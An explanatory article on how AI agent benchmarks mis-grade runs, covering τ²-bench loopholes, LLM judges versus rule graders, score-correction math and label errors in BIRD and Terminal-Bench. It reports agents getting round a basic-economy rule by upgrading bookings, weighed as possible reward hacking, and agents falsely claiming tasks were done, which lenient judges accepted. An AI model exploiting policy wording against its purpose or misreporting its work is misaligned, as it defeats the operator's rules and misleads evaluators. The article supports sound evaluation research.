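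*Soteria* (2026) reports another example, in which GPT-5.4-mini was asked to cancel the same two reservations for the customer with the $708 total. It upgraded one of them to business class to make it eligible, then cancelled both. The benchmark gave it full credit. *Soteria* calls the upgrade an unintended workaround and counts it as a violation. But the benchmark compares whole databases, so an upgrade that wasn't among the gold actions would presumably have caused a mismatch. Vaghasiya and colleagues also say the customer had requested the upgrade. The benchmark appears to require an upgrade that unlocks a cancellation in one task, and to fail an upgrade that unlocks a flight change in another.

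The case against the workaround rests on the purpose of the rule. Airlines sell basic economy cheaply because the customer gives up the right to change plans, and a rule that any agent can get around in two steps doesn't protect that arrangement. The system card describes the result as one "the policy was designed to prevent". A human employee who noticed the gap might ask a supervisor before using it. An agent that handles thousands of conversations could turn an oversight in the policy into standard practice, and customers would soon learn that telling a sad story helps. Anthropic's launch post calls the solution legitimate but acknowledges that, in other contexts, getting around intended constraints could count as reward hacking, which means exploiting the wording of a rule or goal in a way nobody intended.

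A customer who pays for economy and keeps the economy seat has bought a ticket that allows changes, so failing the agent for selling it seems harsh. But if the agent then moves the customer back to basic economy, the customer ends up with a changed basic economy ticket, which the rule forbids. A final state can distinguish these outcomes, but the benchmark stored only the refusal.

The policy text doesn't settle whether the upgrade is acceptable, so this is best treated as a task defect and fixed in the policy. When Anthropic's researchers added wording to rule out any route to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes.

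Anthropic also submitted a corrected set of airline tasks to the benchmark's maintainers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original tasks and 87.8% on the corrected ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 70% to 77.4%. The corrections covered several faults in the tasks and their grading, so Opus's 17.7-point gain can't be attributed to the loopholes alone. Anthropic advises against using the airline section to compare models or measure how well they follow a policy, because of the loopholes in the original policy.

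## How often do official verdicts disagree with careful reviewers?

To measure how often a benchmark's verdicts are wrong, people have to read many complete trajectories, decide whether each one succeeded, and compare their decisions with the official verdicts. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 did this for tool calls, web browsing, desktop software and customer service. They also provide much of the evidence on LLM judges, the usual substitute when there is no stored gold label.

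### Disputed verdicts on four tool-calling benchmarks

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one agent on each of four benchmarks. Their experts disagreed with 92 of the 496 official verdicts, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | How it grades | Agent | Tasks | Disputed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | AST matching and final state | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| τ²-bench retail | final database and required statements | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
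| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge with a list of reference claims | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge that reads the trajectory | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools.

The two benchmarks with judges have the highest and second-lowest rates, so the table doesn't show whether judges or rules are worse. It also can't separate the benchmark's effect on the rate from the agent's. An agent that tends to take unusual routes gives a strict rule more chances to be wrong, so another model could produce quite different rates on the same tasks.

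The direction of the errors is known only for τ²-bench, where the benchmark wrongly failed eight runs and wrongly passed three. In one of the three wrong passes, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without making the returns. The run passed because the gold label was an unchanged database. The label is wrong if the customer was entitled to the returns, but if the task's author meant the agent to hand the case over, the experts were wrong to dispute the pass.

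For BFCL, the researchers looked more closely at 50 multi-turn tasks. The benchmark marked 25 of them as failures, 20 because the final state didn't match the reference. Some of those 20 mismatches came from punctuation or fields unrelated to the request, while in others the agent had left out a required action. The paper doesn't count the two groups separately, so it's unclear how many of the 20 were grading errors.

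In the paper's main example of a wrongful failure, the customer's total was $708, but the gold label required "1628" because it included flights the customer was cancelling. The paper lists this example under τ²-bench retail, although flights belong to the airline domain. Either some of the 112 tasks weren't retail tasks or the example came from a different set, so the 9.8% is less certain as a figure for retail.

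Im's hand-labelled episodes suggest an error rate of 18.2% for τ²-bench, counting both wrong passes and wrong failures. That is nearly twice the rate that Vaghasiya and colleagues found, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because Im's episodes include the airline domain and used older models. Reviewers also disagree with each other, as Im's two annotators did at first, and Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report how often their three experts agreed. A different panel might therefore have agreed with the benchmark on some of the 92 disputed verdicts.

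### Running the same benchmark 23 times

*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had the most disputed verdicts, and its scores also change a lot from run to run. It has 95 everyday tasks for agents with access to 527 tools. Many tasks depend on news, prices or weather, so a stored answer would soon be out of date. An LLM judge therefore grades each run using the task, the trajectory, the tool descriptions and a list of key points, which are the subtasks the agent has to complete.

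The judge's accuracy depends on the model behind it. Mo and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on runs by Claude models. They recommend DeepSeek-V3, for which the paper gives an agreement rate of 81.05% in one place and 78.95% in another. GPT-4.1 mini's rate was about 75%.

Vaghasiya and colleagues used a version of the benchmark that runs on GPT-4.1 mini by default. It also has a model write new key points every time, and uses the human-written ones only if this fails. Its verdicts agreed with the experts' 69% of the time. Mo and colleagues found that most judges agreed with people more often when a model had written the key points, so the new key points may not explain the disagreement. The agent was also different, and its trajectories may have been harder to judge.

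Vaghasiya and colleagues then ran the same setup 23 times. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. The standard deviation is a better guide than the 18.9-point range to how far one run may be from the average, because the range tends to grow with the number of runs.

For comparison, suppose that the agent had the same 69.4% chance of passing every task, independently of the others. The standard deviation would then be

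$$\sqrt{\frac{0.694 \times 0.306}{95}} \approx 4.7 \text{ points}.$$

Real tasks should produce less variation than this, because an agent passes some of them nearly every time and fails others nearly every time. The observed 5.4 points may mean that something, such as a tool server going down, sometimes affects many tasks in the same run, but 23 runs are too few to be sure.

Each rerun produced new trajectories as well as new verdicts, so the variation comes from both the agent and the grading. Im's judge, which also ran on GPT-4.1 mini, nearly always returned the same verdict when it graded an unchanged τ²-bench transcript twice. The agent's behaviour and the rewritten key points are therefore more plausible causes of most of the spread than random changes in the judge's final decision. Grading one fixed set of trajectories many times, with and without new key points, would show how much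 each contributes.

### Wrongly failed runs on computers and websites

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Four of the benchmarks test web browsing or office work in a browser, and the fifth is OSWorld.

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Agent succeeded | Task was broken | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
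|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All five | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The 95% interval for the total is 10.4% to 22.0%. The samples for individual benchmarks are so small that WorkArena's zero doesn't show that its checks are reliable, and WebArena's true rate could easily be half or twice the measured rate.

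The 15.3% combines two kinds of cases. In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent completed the task but the grader rejected the result. For example, a WebArena agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book. The other seven runs (4.7%) had defective tasks. One OSWorld task asks for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery, and some AssistantBench runs ended at a failed search engine or a CAPTCHA. In these seven runs, the user didn't get what they asked for, but the failures are not evidence about the agent's ability.

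Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so they couldn't find any false positives. This kind of audit could find no errors even in a benchmark that wrongly passed half of its runs. Their percentage is also a share of the failures, so it isn't comparable with the 18.5% that Vaghasiya and colleagues calculated over passes and failures together.

The labels also depended partly on language models. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each labelled all 150 runs. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including every run where the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure. For the other 46 runs, the final label is the one both models gave, so a mistake they both made would have stayed in the results.

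On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of official verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups. The groups agreed on 85.6% of these runs, with a Cohen's κ of 0.59, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These were mostly the difficult runs, so agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary sample. But the published interval accounts only for the random selection of runs, not for uncertainty about how to label them.

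The number of grading errors reviewers find also depends on what they can see. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, the number of wrongly rejected successes that GPT-5.5 found dropped from 14 to 8, and the number Claude found dropped from 10 to 6. Someone auditing a benchmark from text logs alone could therefore conclude that its grader is much better than it is.

### Rules and judges on the same web runs

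The web runs in that audit came from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a larger collection of 1,302 trajectories from four models on five web benchmarks. Six experts labelled the trajectories. On a subset that a second expert also labelled, the two experts agreed 89.3% of the time.

Lù and colleagues compared the experts' labels with the benchmarks' rule-based graders and with 12 LLM judges. They report precision, the share of passed runs that really succeeded, and recall, the share of successful runs that the grader passed. The rules had 83.8% precision and 55.9% recall. No judge had precision above 70%, but every judge had higher recall than the rules.

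These figures convert to errors per 100 runs that the experts considered successful. The judges in the middle three rows read a text version of the final page.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Successes wrongly failed | Failures wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 44 | 11 |
| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 17 | 36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge | 68.8% | 81.6% | 18 | 37 |
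| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 64.3% | 89.8% | 10 | 50 |
| NNetNav judge | 52.5% | 82.4% | 18 | 75 |

The rules and the GPT-4o judge make almost the same number of mistakes, 55 and 53, but the rules mostly reject successful runs, while the judge mostly accepts failed ones. For every 100 successes the experts found, the rules count 67 and the judge counts 119. Which is worse depends on the use. A developer choosing successful runs as training examples would prefer the rules, since they let fewer bad runs through. The judge's total is closer to the experts', but partly because its two kinds of mistake cancel out.

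The rules often fail a run because the answer contains extra words. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answered in a full sentence failed because the grader accepted only "Acadia National Park". This is a matching error, and a person or a language model would readily accept the sentence.

The judges, in contrast, tend to accept the agent's account. In one run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column, but the agent opened one from the first row. It wrote that it had found the right product, and the judge repeated this claim. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the basket and stopped, but the judge described it as purchased.

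The two web studies give similar estimates of the share of runs failed by WebArena's rules that were actually successful. Across the four agents, Lù and colleagues' experts passed an average of 38.3% of WebArena runs, while the rules passed 26.1% with a precision of 79.0%. These figures imply that about 24% of the runs the rules failed were successes. Dong and colleagues found 21.7%. For VisualWebArena, the same calculation gives 15%, compared with Dong and colleagues' 13.0%. The studies used different reviewers but overlapping runs, so their agreement isn't a replication on new data.

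Reviewers can miss the same errors, however. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, had an expert re-check 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench annotators had labelled successful, and the expert rejected eight. One task asked for the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent had chosen a screenshot from a phone. If many of the original success labels are too generous, the table understates how well the rules perform and overstates how well the judges do.

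### Newer judges are often too strict

The judges in *AgentRewardBench* ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so today's judges may not be as lenient. Rosset and colleagues tested two existing judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, with their original models and with the newer GPT-5.2. They also built their own judge, the Universal Verifier. For two sets of human-labeled runs, the table gives false positives as a share of failed runs and false negatives as a share of successful runs.

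| Judge | Model | False positives, internal set | False negatives, internal set | False positives, outside set | False negatives, outside set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

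Upgrading the model made both older judges pass fewer bad runs and fail more good ones. With GPT-5.2, WebJudge failed more than half of the successful runs in the internal set. Anyone who chose these judges because they accept unusual solutions would have lost much of that benefit after the upgrade.

The Universal Verifier has a better balance, which Rosset and colleagues attribute to its design. It writes a list of criteria from the task before it sees the run, so it can't adapt them to what the agent did. It then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives them more weight than the agent's account. Finally, it decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The researchers tuned it on the internal set, so the outside set of 106 runs is the fairer test. On that set, its κ with the human labels was 0.58, while the human annotators' κ with each other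 was between 0.53 and 0.57. It still rejected nearly a third of the runs that people accepted.

Some of those failure verdicts may have been correct. After the outside annotators read the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. In one case, an agent had set all the right filters for a used Porsche, but a cheaper car was visible in the results. Annotators may also have deferred to a confident explanation, so not every change necessarily corrected a mistake.

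Judges in two other recent benchmarks were stricter than human reviewers, so their scores are probably a little too low. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a judge running on Claude Sonnet failed 12 of the 44 tool-calling runs that three people had passed by majority vote, and passed 2 of the 56 that they had failed. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which tests how agents recover from errors across desktop applications, a judge disagreed with people on 5 of 80 tasks, each time by failing a success.

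A judge can also use more than the screenshots. The verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026) inspects the running environment, for example to check whether a setting has changed. On OSWorld its false-positive rate was 13.9%, compared with 27.9% for a judge that used a vision-language model. Part of this improvement may come from the 22% of runs on which the verifier gave no verdict, since counting those as failures can't add false positives.

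### Forbidden changes after a polite conversation

Customer-service tasks are harder for a judge because the transcript can look fine even when the agent has done something the policy forbids. Im's judge disagreed with τ²-bench's own scoring in nearly half of the episodes, and in almost all of those it was more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed 17 of the 1,153 that the benchmark passed.

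Im also checked whether the judge had passed the 11 forbidden changes in the hand-labelled episodes only because long tool results were cut short. The judge still passed 10 of them when given the full transcript, and adding the airline's or shop's policy to the prompt didn't help.

The simple check that caught all 11 has three steps:

1. Look at the gold actions. If at least one of them changes the database, the task expects a change.
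2. Look at the log. If the agent made a call of that kind and got no error, a change occurred.
3. Pass the episode if a change was expected and occurred, or if neither is true.

The check was almost certain to catch all 11 episodes because of how Im selected them. Im counted an episode if the human annotators considered the agent's decision wrong and the agent had made a change that the task didn't expect. Unexpected changes are exactly what the check detects, so the result isn't independent evidence that the check works, though it does show how much the judge missed.

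A wider comparison uses the 53 episodes in which the annotators disagreed with what the agent changed or left unchanged, and the 55 in which they found nothing wrong. All judges in this table received the full transcript.

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini judge | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini judge with the policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
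| GPT-5.6 Sol judge | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge with the policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple check | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| τ²-bench's own scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The simple check missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions. In 25 of those, the task required a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. For example, the simple check would pass an agent that cancels the wrong booking. The stronger judge caught more of the wrong decisions but also failed more good episodes.

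When given the policy, that judge failed almost every episode, including 40 of the 55 correct ones. *PROBE* (2026) reports a similar result. On four policies that a program alone can't check, its judge found violations in 77% of 207 cases, while people found them in 20%. A policy document lists many conditions, and a strict reader can usually find one that the agent didn't visibly meet. People seem better at telling which conditions matter, although even Im's annotators agreed less about policy than about whether the agent had handled the request.

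The simple check also uses gold information, which gives it an advantage over the judges. It needs only one fact per task, but that fact can be wrong if the gold actions are wrong. In the three old τ-bench airline tasks where the customer needed a change but the list of gold actions was empty, the check would have failed an agent that made the change.

Im suggests that a company could use the check on real conversations by deciding in advance whether each type of request should lead to a change. That may work for requests such as checking an order's status, which should never change anything. It won't work for cancellations, because whether one is allowed depends on the fare, the booking date and the customer's reasons. Somebody would have to apply the policy to each booking to know whether to expect a change, and the check was supposed to avoid that judgment.

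### Should a judge see the gold answer?

One way to combine the two approaches is to give the judge the gold call and let it decide whether a different call is equivalent. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges with and without the gold sequence on 3,808 synthetic tasks, most of which take several tool calls. As the requests became vaguer, the judges' scores moved further from those of a reference program, about 1.5 times faster without the gold sequence. On the vaguest requests, most judges without the gold sequence were within a few points of each other, whatever their size.

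These results need careful interpretation because the reference program is itself a matcher. It compares function and argument names and the position of each call, so a judge scores lower if it correctly accepts calls in a different order. In a check of 120 tasks, a human annotator agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores overall but only 82.5% of its argument scores, where the program penalised extra arguments that the function allows.

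The gold sequence didn't help every judge. It moved GPT-5.4's scores 1.5 points further from the program's, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3.9 points further. Verma and colleagues think these judges follow the gold sequence too closely and penalise harmless differences. But when they gave Gemini a gold sequence from an unrelated task, it agreed with the program on medium and hard requests just as much as it did with the right sequence. If Gemini had been comparing the agent's calls with the gold calls, the wrong sequence should have made its verdicts much worse, so perhaps any reference makes it stricter.

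A judge that does follow the gold answer has the same weakness as a matcher when that answer is wrong. It would presumably reject the $708 total because the label is $1,628. A judge without the label could work out from the transcript that $708 is correct, which is its main advantage over any kind of gold label. It can also grade tasks that have many good answers or answers that change every day. But it has to work out the right answer itself, and it may accept the agent's version of events. A judge's strictness also depends on the model and the prompt, so scores from different judges aren't comparable even on the same tasks.

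Vaghasiya and colleagues propose a division of labour in their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas. After each turn, small programs check facts about the environment, such as whether a file exists or a calendar entry has the right date. If $g_j(s)$ is 1 when the state $s$ passes check $j$, the turn passes only if

$$\prod_{j=1}^{m} g_j(s) = 1,$$

so one failed check is enough to fail it. An LLM judge then assesses only what a program can't easily test, such as whether the agent explained the result clearly, and it can't overrule a failed check. If a tool call returns an error, the agent gets a limited chance to correct it, and the benchmark records separately whether it succeeded at the first attempt or after a repair.

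In a test of the design with six models on 70 tasks each, the benchmark's verdicts matched those of human experts in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%). In all 19 disagreements, the benchmark failed a run that the experts accepted.

This is better than the agreement on any of the four benchmarks they audited, but they wrote the tasks and checks themselves and were promoting the result. The tasks were also fairly easy, since the experts passed 87% of the runs. That left only 55 failures that the benchmark could have wrongly passed, so a false positive rate of a few percent could easily have gone unnoticed.

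We can also learn little about the judge from these results, because it changed the outcome of only two of the 420 runs (348 passed all the state checks and 346 passed overall). At least 17 of the 19 mistakes must have come from the state checks, which are supposed to be the reliable part. These checks are gold labels too, and if an author writes them too narrowly, they will reject good work as a gold database does. GPT-4o mini lost six runs this way and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost none, so even a grader that is right 95% of the time can penalise some models more than others.

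## How do grading errors change scores and rankings?

When grading errors lower some models' scores more than others', as in the Tool-Veritas test, they also change the comparison between two agents. The size of that change depends mostly on whether the grader makes the same mistakes at the same rate for both.

### From true success to the observed score

Let $p$ be the share of tasks that an agent really completes. Let $a$ be the false negative rate, meaning the share of its successes that the grader fails, and $b$ the false positive rate, meaning the share of its failures that the grader passes. (In the earlier formula for wrong labels, $a$ stood for the agent's ability.) The observed score $q$ adds up the successes that the grader recognises and the failures that it misses:

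$$q = p(1-a) + (1-p)b = b + Jp, \qquad J = 1 - a - b.$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that passes failures as often as successes.

If two agents have the same $a$ and $b$, the term $b$ cancels when we subtract their scores:

$$q_A - q_B = J\,(p_A - p_B).$$

As long as $J$ is positive, the better agent still scores higher on average, but by a smaller margin. Lù and colleagues' figures for WebArena's rules imply $a \approx 0.46$ and $b \approx 0.09$, so $J \approx 0.45$, and a true gap of 10 points would appear as 4.5. Sampling noise doesn't shrink along with the gap, so separating the two agents would take about five times as many tasks ($1/J^2$).

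Anyone who knows the two rates can undo the distortion:

$$p = \frac{q - b}{J}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. In practice nobody knows the rates exactly, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a calibration set, a sample of outputs with known correct verdicts. Dividing by $J$ magnifies errors in the observed score. With $J = 0.45$, a two-point error becomes a 4.4-point error in the corrected score.

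### When the better agent scores lower

Now suppose that the grader rejects more of one agent's correct work:

| Agent | True success $p$ | False negative rate $a$ | False positive rate $b$ | Observed score $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 15% | 2% | 72.55% |
| B | 80% | 5% | 2% | 76.40% |

Agent A is five points better but scores almost four points lower. Even a false negative rate of about 10.5% would erase its lead.

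False negatives are less likely to change the ranking of weaker agents, because these agents have fewer successes for the grader to reject. If A completed 25% of the tasks and B completed 20%, A's false negative rate would have to exceed about 24% before B overtook it. False positives matter most for weak agents, which have more failures that the grader could wrongly accept.

Agents are likely to differ in $a$ because of their answer style and their training. An agent that answers WebArena's questions in full sentences loses points that a terser agent doesn't, even if both find the right answer. An agent trained on a benchmark's own data, or on data from the same annotators, learns to write a date or open an app the way the gold actions do. This lets its developer raise the score by lowering $a$, without the agent completing any more tasks.

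Correcting the scores doesn't help if the correction uses the same grading error rates for every agent. Applying the rates measured on agent B's runs to both agents would give corrected scores of 80.0% for B and 75.9% for A, so B's false lead would grow slightly.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can happen with real models. LLM judges graded two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge had $J = 0.18$ for answers by Gemma 3 12B and $0.53$ for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. A correction that assumed the judge's error rates were the same for both models could produce a confident but wrong ranking. The judge was itself a Gemma model, but a Mistral judge had a similar imbalance, so a shared model family probably isn't the whole explanation. The study used written answers rather than agent actions, but the same arithmetic applies.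 Having people label a sample of each agent's runs is safer but costs more.

### Wrong labels and shared mistakes

Wrong gold labels lower the maximum score by the same amount for every correct agent, as in τ-bench, so on their own they don't change how those agents rank. Rankings change when some agents repeat the annotators' mistakes more often than others.

In an invented example, 30% of the labels are wrong. Agent C acts correctly on 80% of both the sound and the mislabelled tasks and never makes the same mistake as an annotator, so it scores $0.7 \times 0.8 = 56\%$. Agent D also acts correctly on 80% of the sound tasks, but on the mislabelled ones it acts correctly 40% of the time and repeats the annotator's mistake 50% of the time. D scores $0.56 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 71\%$, which is 15 points higher than C, even though its true success rate is 68%, 12 points lower than C's.

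### The text-to-SQL leaderboard

Something like this may have happened on BIRD, a popular text-to-SQL benchmark. An agent receives a question about a database and writes a query in SQL, the standard database language. The grader runs both the agent's query and the gold query and compares the results. A correct query can therefore pass even if it is written differently from the gold query, but it can fail if the gold query is wrong.

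Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited two sets of these questions in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. A language model flagged suspicious items, and experts checked every flag and then looked for similar errors elsewhere. They found faults in 263 of 498 BIRD Mini-Dev items (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow items with public gold queries (62.8%).

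Those rates include ambiguous questions, which are task defects. Excluding every item with an ambiguity leaves 185 faulty items in BIRD Mini-Dev (37%) and 58 in Spider 2.0-Snow (48%). Most of the remaining faults are in the gold query. For instance, one BIRD question asks for the percentage of trading cards without a power value that are available in French. The gold query counts each card once for every language it appears in and returns 13%, so an agent that gives the correct answer, 48%, is marked wrong.

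To measure the effect on scores, Jin and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of the 1,534 items in BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them. They ran 16 open-source agents on the original and corrected versions. They also tested a version in which people repaired only the gold queries, not the questions, which comes close to isolating the effect of label errors. The table shows seven of the 16 agents, with their ranks in brackets.

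| Agent | Original | Only gold queries corrected | Fully corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1) | 69% (13) | 71% (7) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2) | 71% (7) | 69% (11) |
| GSR | 66% (4) | 75% (3) | 68% (13) |
| GenaSQL | 64% (6) | 75% (3) | 81% (1) |
| CHESS | 62% (7) | 80% (1) | 81% (1) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14) | 70% (10) | 75% (5) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% (15) | 58% (15) | 52% (16) |

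After the full correction, 12 agents scored higher and four scored lower, with relative changes from −7% to +31%. Agents moved up or down the ranking by as many as nine places. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.32, where 1 would mean an unchanged order.

The average score across the 16 agents rose from 62.4% to 70.5%. Correcting only the gold queries raised it to 70.4% and produced a ranking whose correlation with the original, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.40. Correcting the gold queries was therefore enough to produce nearly all of the average rise and much of the change in rankings. Clearer questions still mattered for individual agents such as GSR, which scored much higher before the questions changed.

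The best evidence that agents shared the annotators' mistakes comes from queries where annotators left out DISTINCT, a keyword that stops a query from counting the same thing twice. On two of the 100 items, CHESS included the keyword and failed, while SFT CodeS-15B left it out and passed. Correcting the labels reversed all four verdicts and changed the gap between the two agents by four points.

Training may explain some of this. SFT CodeS-15B is one of four agents whose models were trained specifically for SQL. Those four gained an average of 2.0 points from the full correction, compared with 10.2 for the other 12. This is consistent with models learning annotators' errors by training on their queries, but four agents are too few to establish that. The four also use different models from most of the other 12, ten of which use GPT-4o. An OpenAI model helped find the errors and propose repairs,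 so the new labels could favour the way OpenAI's models interpret questions. Alpha-SQL is some evidence against this, since it gained 13 points with an untuned Qwen model.

With 100 items, the standard error of each score is nearly five points, and ten of the agents originally scored within six points of one another. GSR gained two points but fell nine places because other agents gained more. Rerunning the agents also seems to have added some noise. CHESS gained a net 22 items among those corrected, but its score rose by only 19 points, so it must have lost a net three items among those that nobody had corrected individually.

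Even so, noise is unlikely to explain the whole result. The original order on these 100 items correlated at 0.85 with the order on the full development set. Contextual-SQL went from 11 points ahead of CHESS to 10 points behind, which is a large change for two agents that answered the same questions.

Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) found a lower but still high error rate in BIRD. In *SALUS*, they checked 200 random development-set items by hand and judged 34% wrong, and their automated auditor estimated a rate of about 37% for the full set. They calculate that, with this much error, a gap of less than 5.09 points doesn't reliably separate two systems, and that the top system can't be distinguished from the next 20.

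In November 2025, BIRD-SQL (2025) released a new development set after a team reviewed every item to fix the labels. But 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found remained, so label errors probably affect the new scores too.

Close rankings can be unreliable even with perfect labels. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 leaderboards and found that 12 had several models in the leading tier. A change of one or two places after fixing grading errors may therefore mean little.

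### Terminal-Bench before and after its repair

The Terminal-Bench repair changed scores by similar amounts but left the rankings mostly unchanged. The maintainers released version 2.1 on 6 May 2026 and listed fixes to 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine of these had relied on outside software or data that had since changed, and eight had too little memory, time or other resources for a valid solution to finish reliably. In others, the instructions didn't match the tests. For instance, one task's instructions asked for PostgreSQL, but its tests expected Spark SQL, a different dialect.

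*Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a page by project sponsor Snorkel AI, compares 14 pairings of a model with a harness, the program that gives the model its tools. Score changes ranged from −0.9 to +12.1 points and averaged +4.8. *Benchmarks as Software* covers 19 pairings and reports a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions. No pairing moved more than three places in the ranking.

The score formula helps to separate the part of a repair that affects all agents alike. Suppose a repair changes the error rates to $a'$ and $b'$ for every agent, and let $J' = 1-a'-b'$. Then each new score $q'$ depends only on the old one:

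$$q' = b' + \frac{J'}{J}\,(q - b).$$

If every agent lay on one rising straight line on a graph of new scores against old ones, their order would stay the same. An agent above the line gained more than expected from its old score, and an agent below it gained less.

For Terminal-Bench, the best-fitting line is $q' = 2.1 + 1.04q$, with scores in percent. It predicts that an agent with 58.0% on the old version would gain about four points and score about 62.4% on the new one. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 went from 58.0% to 70.1%, a gain almost eight points larger than predicted. Some of that difference may be sampling noise, since current leaderboard scores have margins of between two and three points.

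That gain reversed a comparison between two harnesses. On version 2.0, Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% with Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness, and 58.0% with Claude Code. On version 2.1, Claude Code was ahead, 70.1% to 63.8%. Someone choosing a harness for this model from the old scores would probably have chosen the worse one. The top two pairings also swapped places, but the gap between them was under three points on both versions, so that swap may be due to chance.

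It isn't clear why Claude Code gained so much, but an earlier repair shows how a defect can affect one harness in particular. The company Z.ai found that some task environments lacked a system package that Claude Code needed, which made the agent crash. Z.ai's environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Version 2.1 has no harness-specific changes, so a fix of this kind can't directly explain Opus 4.6's gain.

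Most of the rise in the average score came from a few tasks that nearly every agent had failed. Pass rates on five tasks went from 15% or less to more than 50%. By the published task rates, these five account for about 3.4 points of a 4.2-point rise. One of them, `polyglot-c-py`, rose from 5% to 80%. However, the size of the gains depends on which runs are counted. The pass rate for `sam-cell-seg`, another of the five, rose by 53 points in *Benchmarks as Software* but by only 1.4 points in Snorkel AI's comparison.

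A task whose grader rejects every correct answer lowers scores without directly favouring any agent that can do it. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks. The instructions for one task ask for a list of drugs written as SMILES strings, a text code for chemical structures, but the grading script looks for ordinary names such as "Foscarnet", so any agent that follows the instructions fails.

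Repairing a faulty task mostly helps agents that can solve it. In Terminal-Bench, 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, and the two weakest agents scored slightly lower after the repair. Such repairs spread the scores out but tend to leave strong agents ahead of weak ones.

Removing false positives, by contrast, lowers the scores of agents that had received credit for wrong outputs, and these are not necessarily the weakest agents overall. In the task `overfull-hbox`, a broken setup had left the tests with nothing to compare the agent's output against, so they passed some wrong outputs. After the repair, the pass rate dropped from 53% to 37%.

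The two benchmarks probably differ so much for the same reason. Terminal-Bench's largest faults rejected almost every agent, while an agent could pass a BIRD item with a wrong label by making the same mistake as the annotator. BIRD's agents also had much closer scores to begin with. Before repairing a faulty item, a maintainer can roughly predict the effect by checking which agents pass it. If none do, the repair will mainly raise the scores of capable agents. If some pass and others fail, the repair is more likely to change the agents' order.

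## What does a reward model learn from labels made by matching?

Developers also train reward models on a matcher's verdicts. A reward model takes a request, the descriptions of the available functions and a proposed tool call, and returns a score. An agent can write, say, 32 different calls and submit the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-n sampling. Reward models can also select training examples or supply the reward in reinforcement learning.

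To train a reward model, a developer needs many calls labeled correct or incorrect. These labels usually come from a program that compares each call with a gold call.

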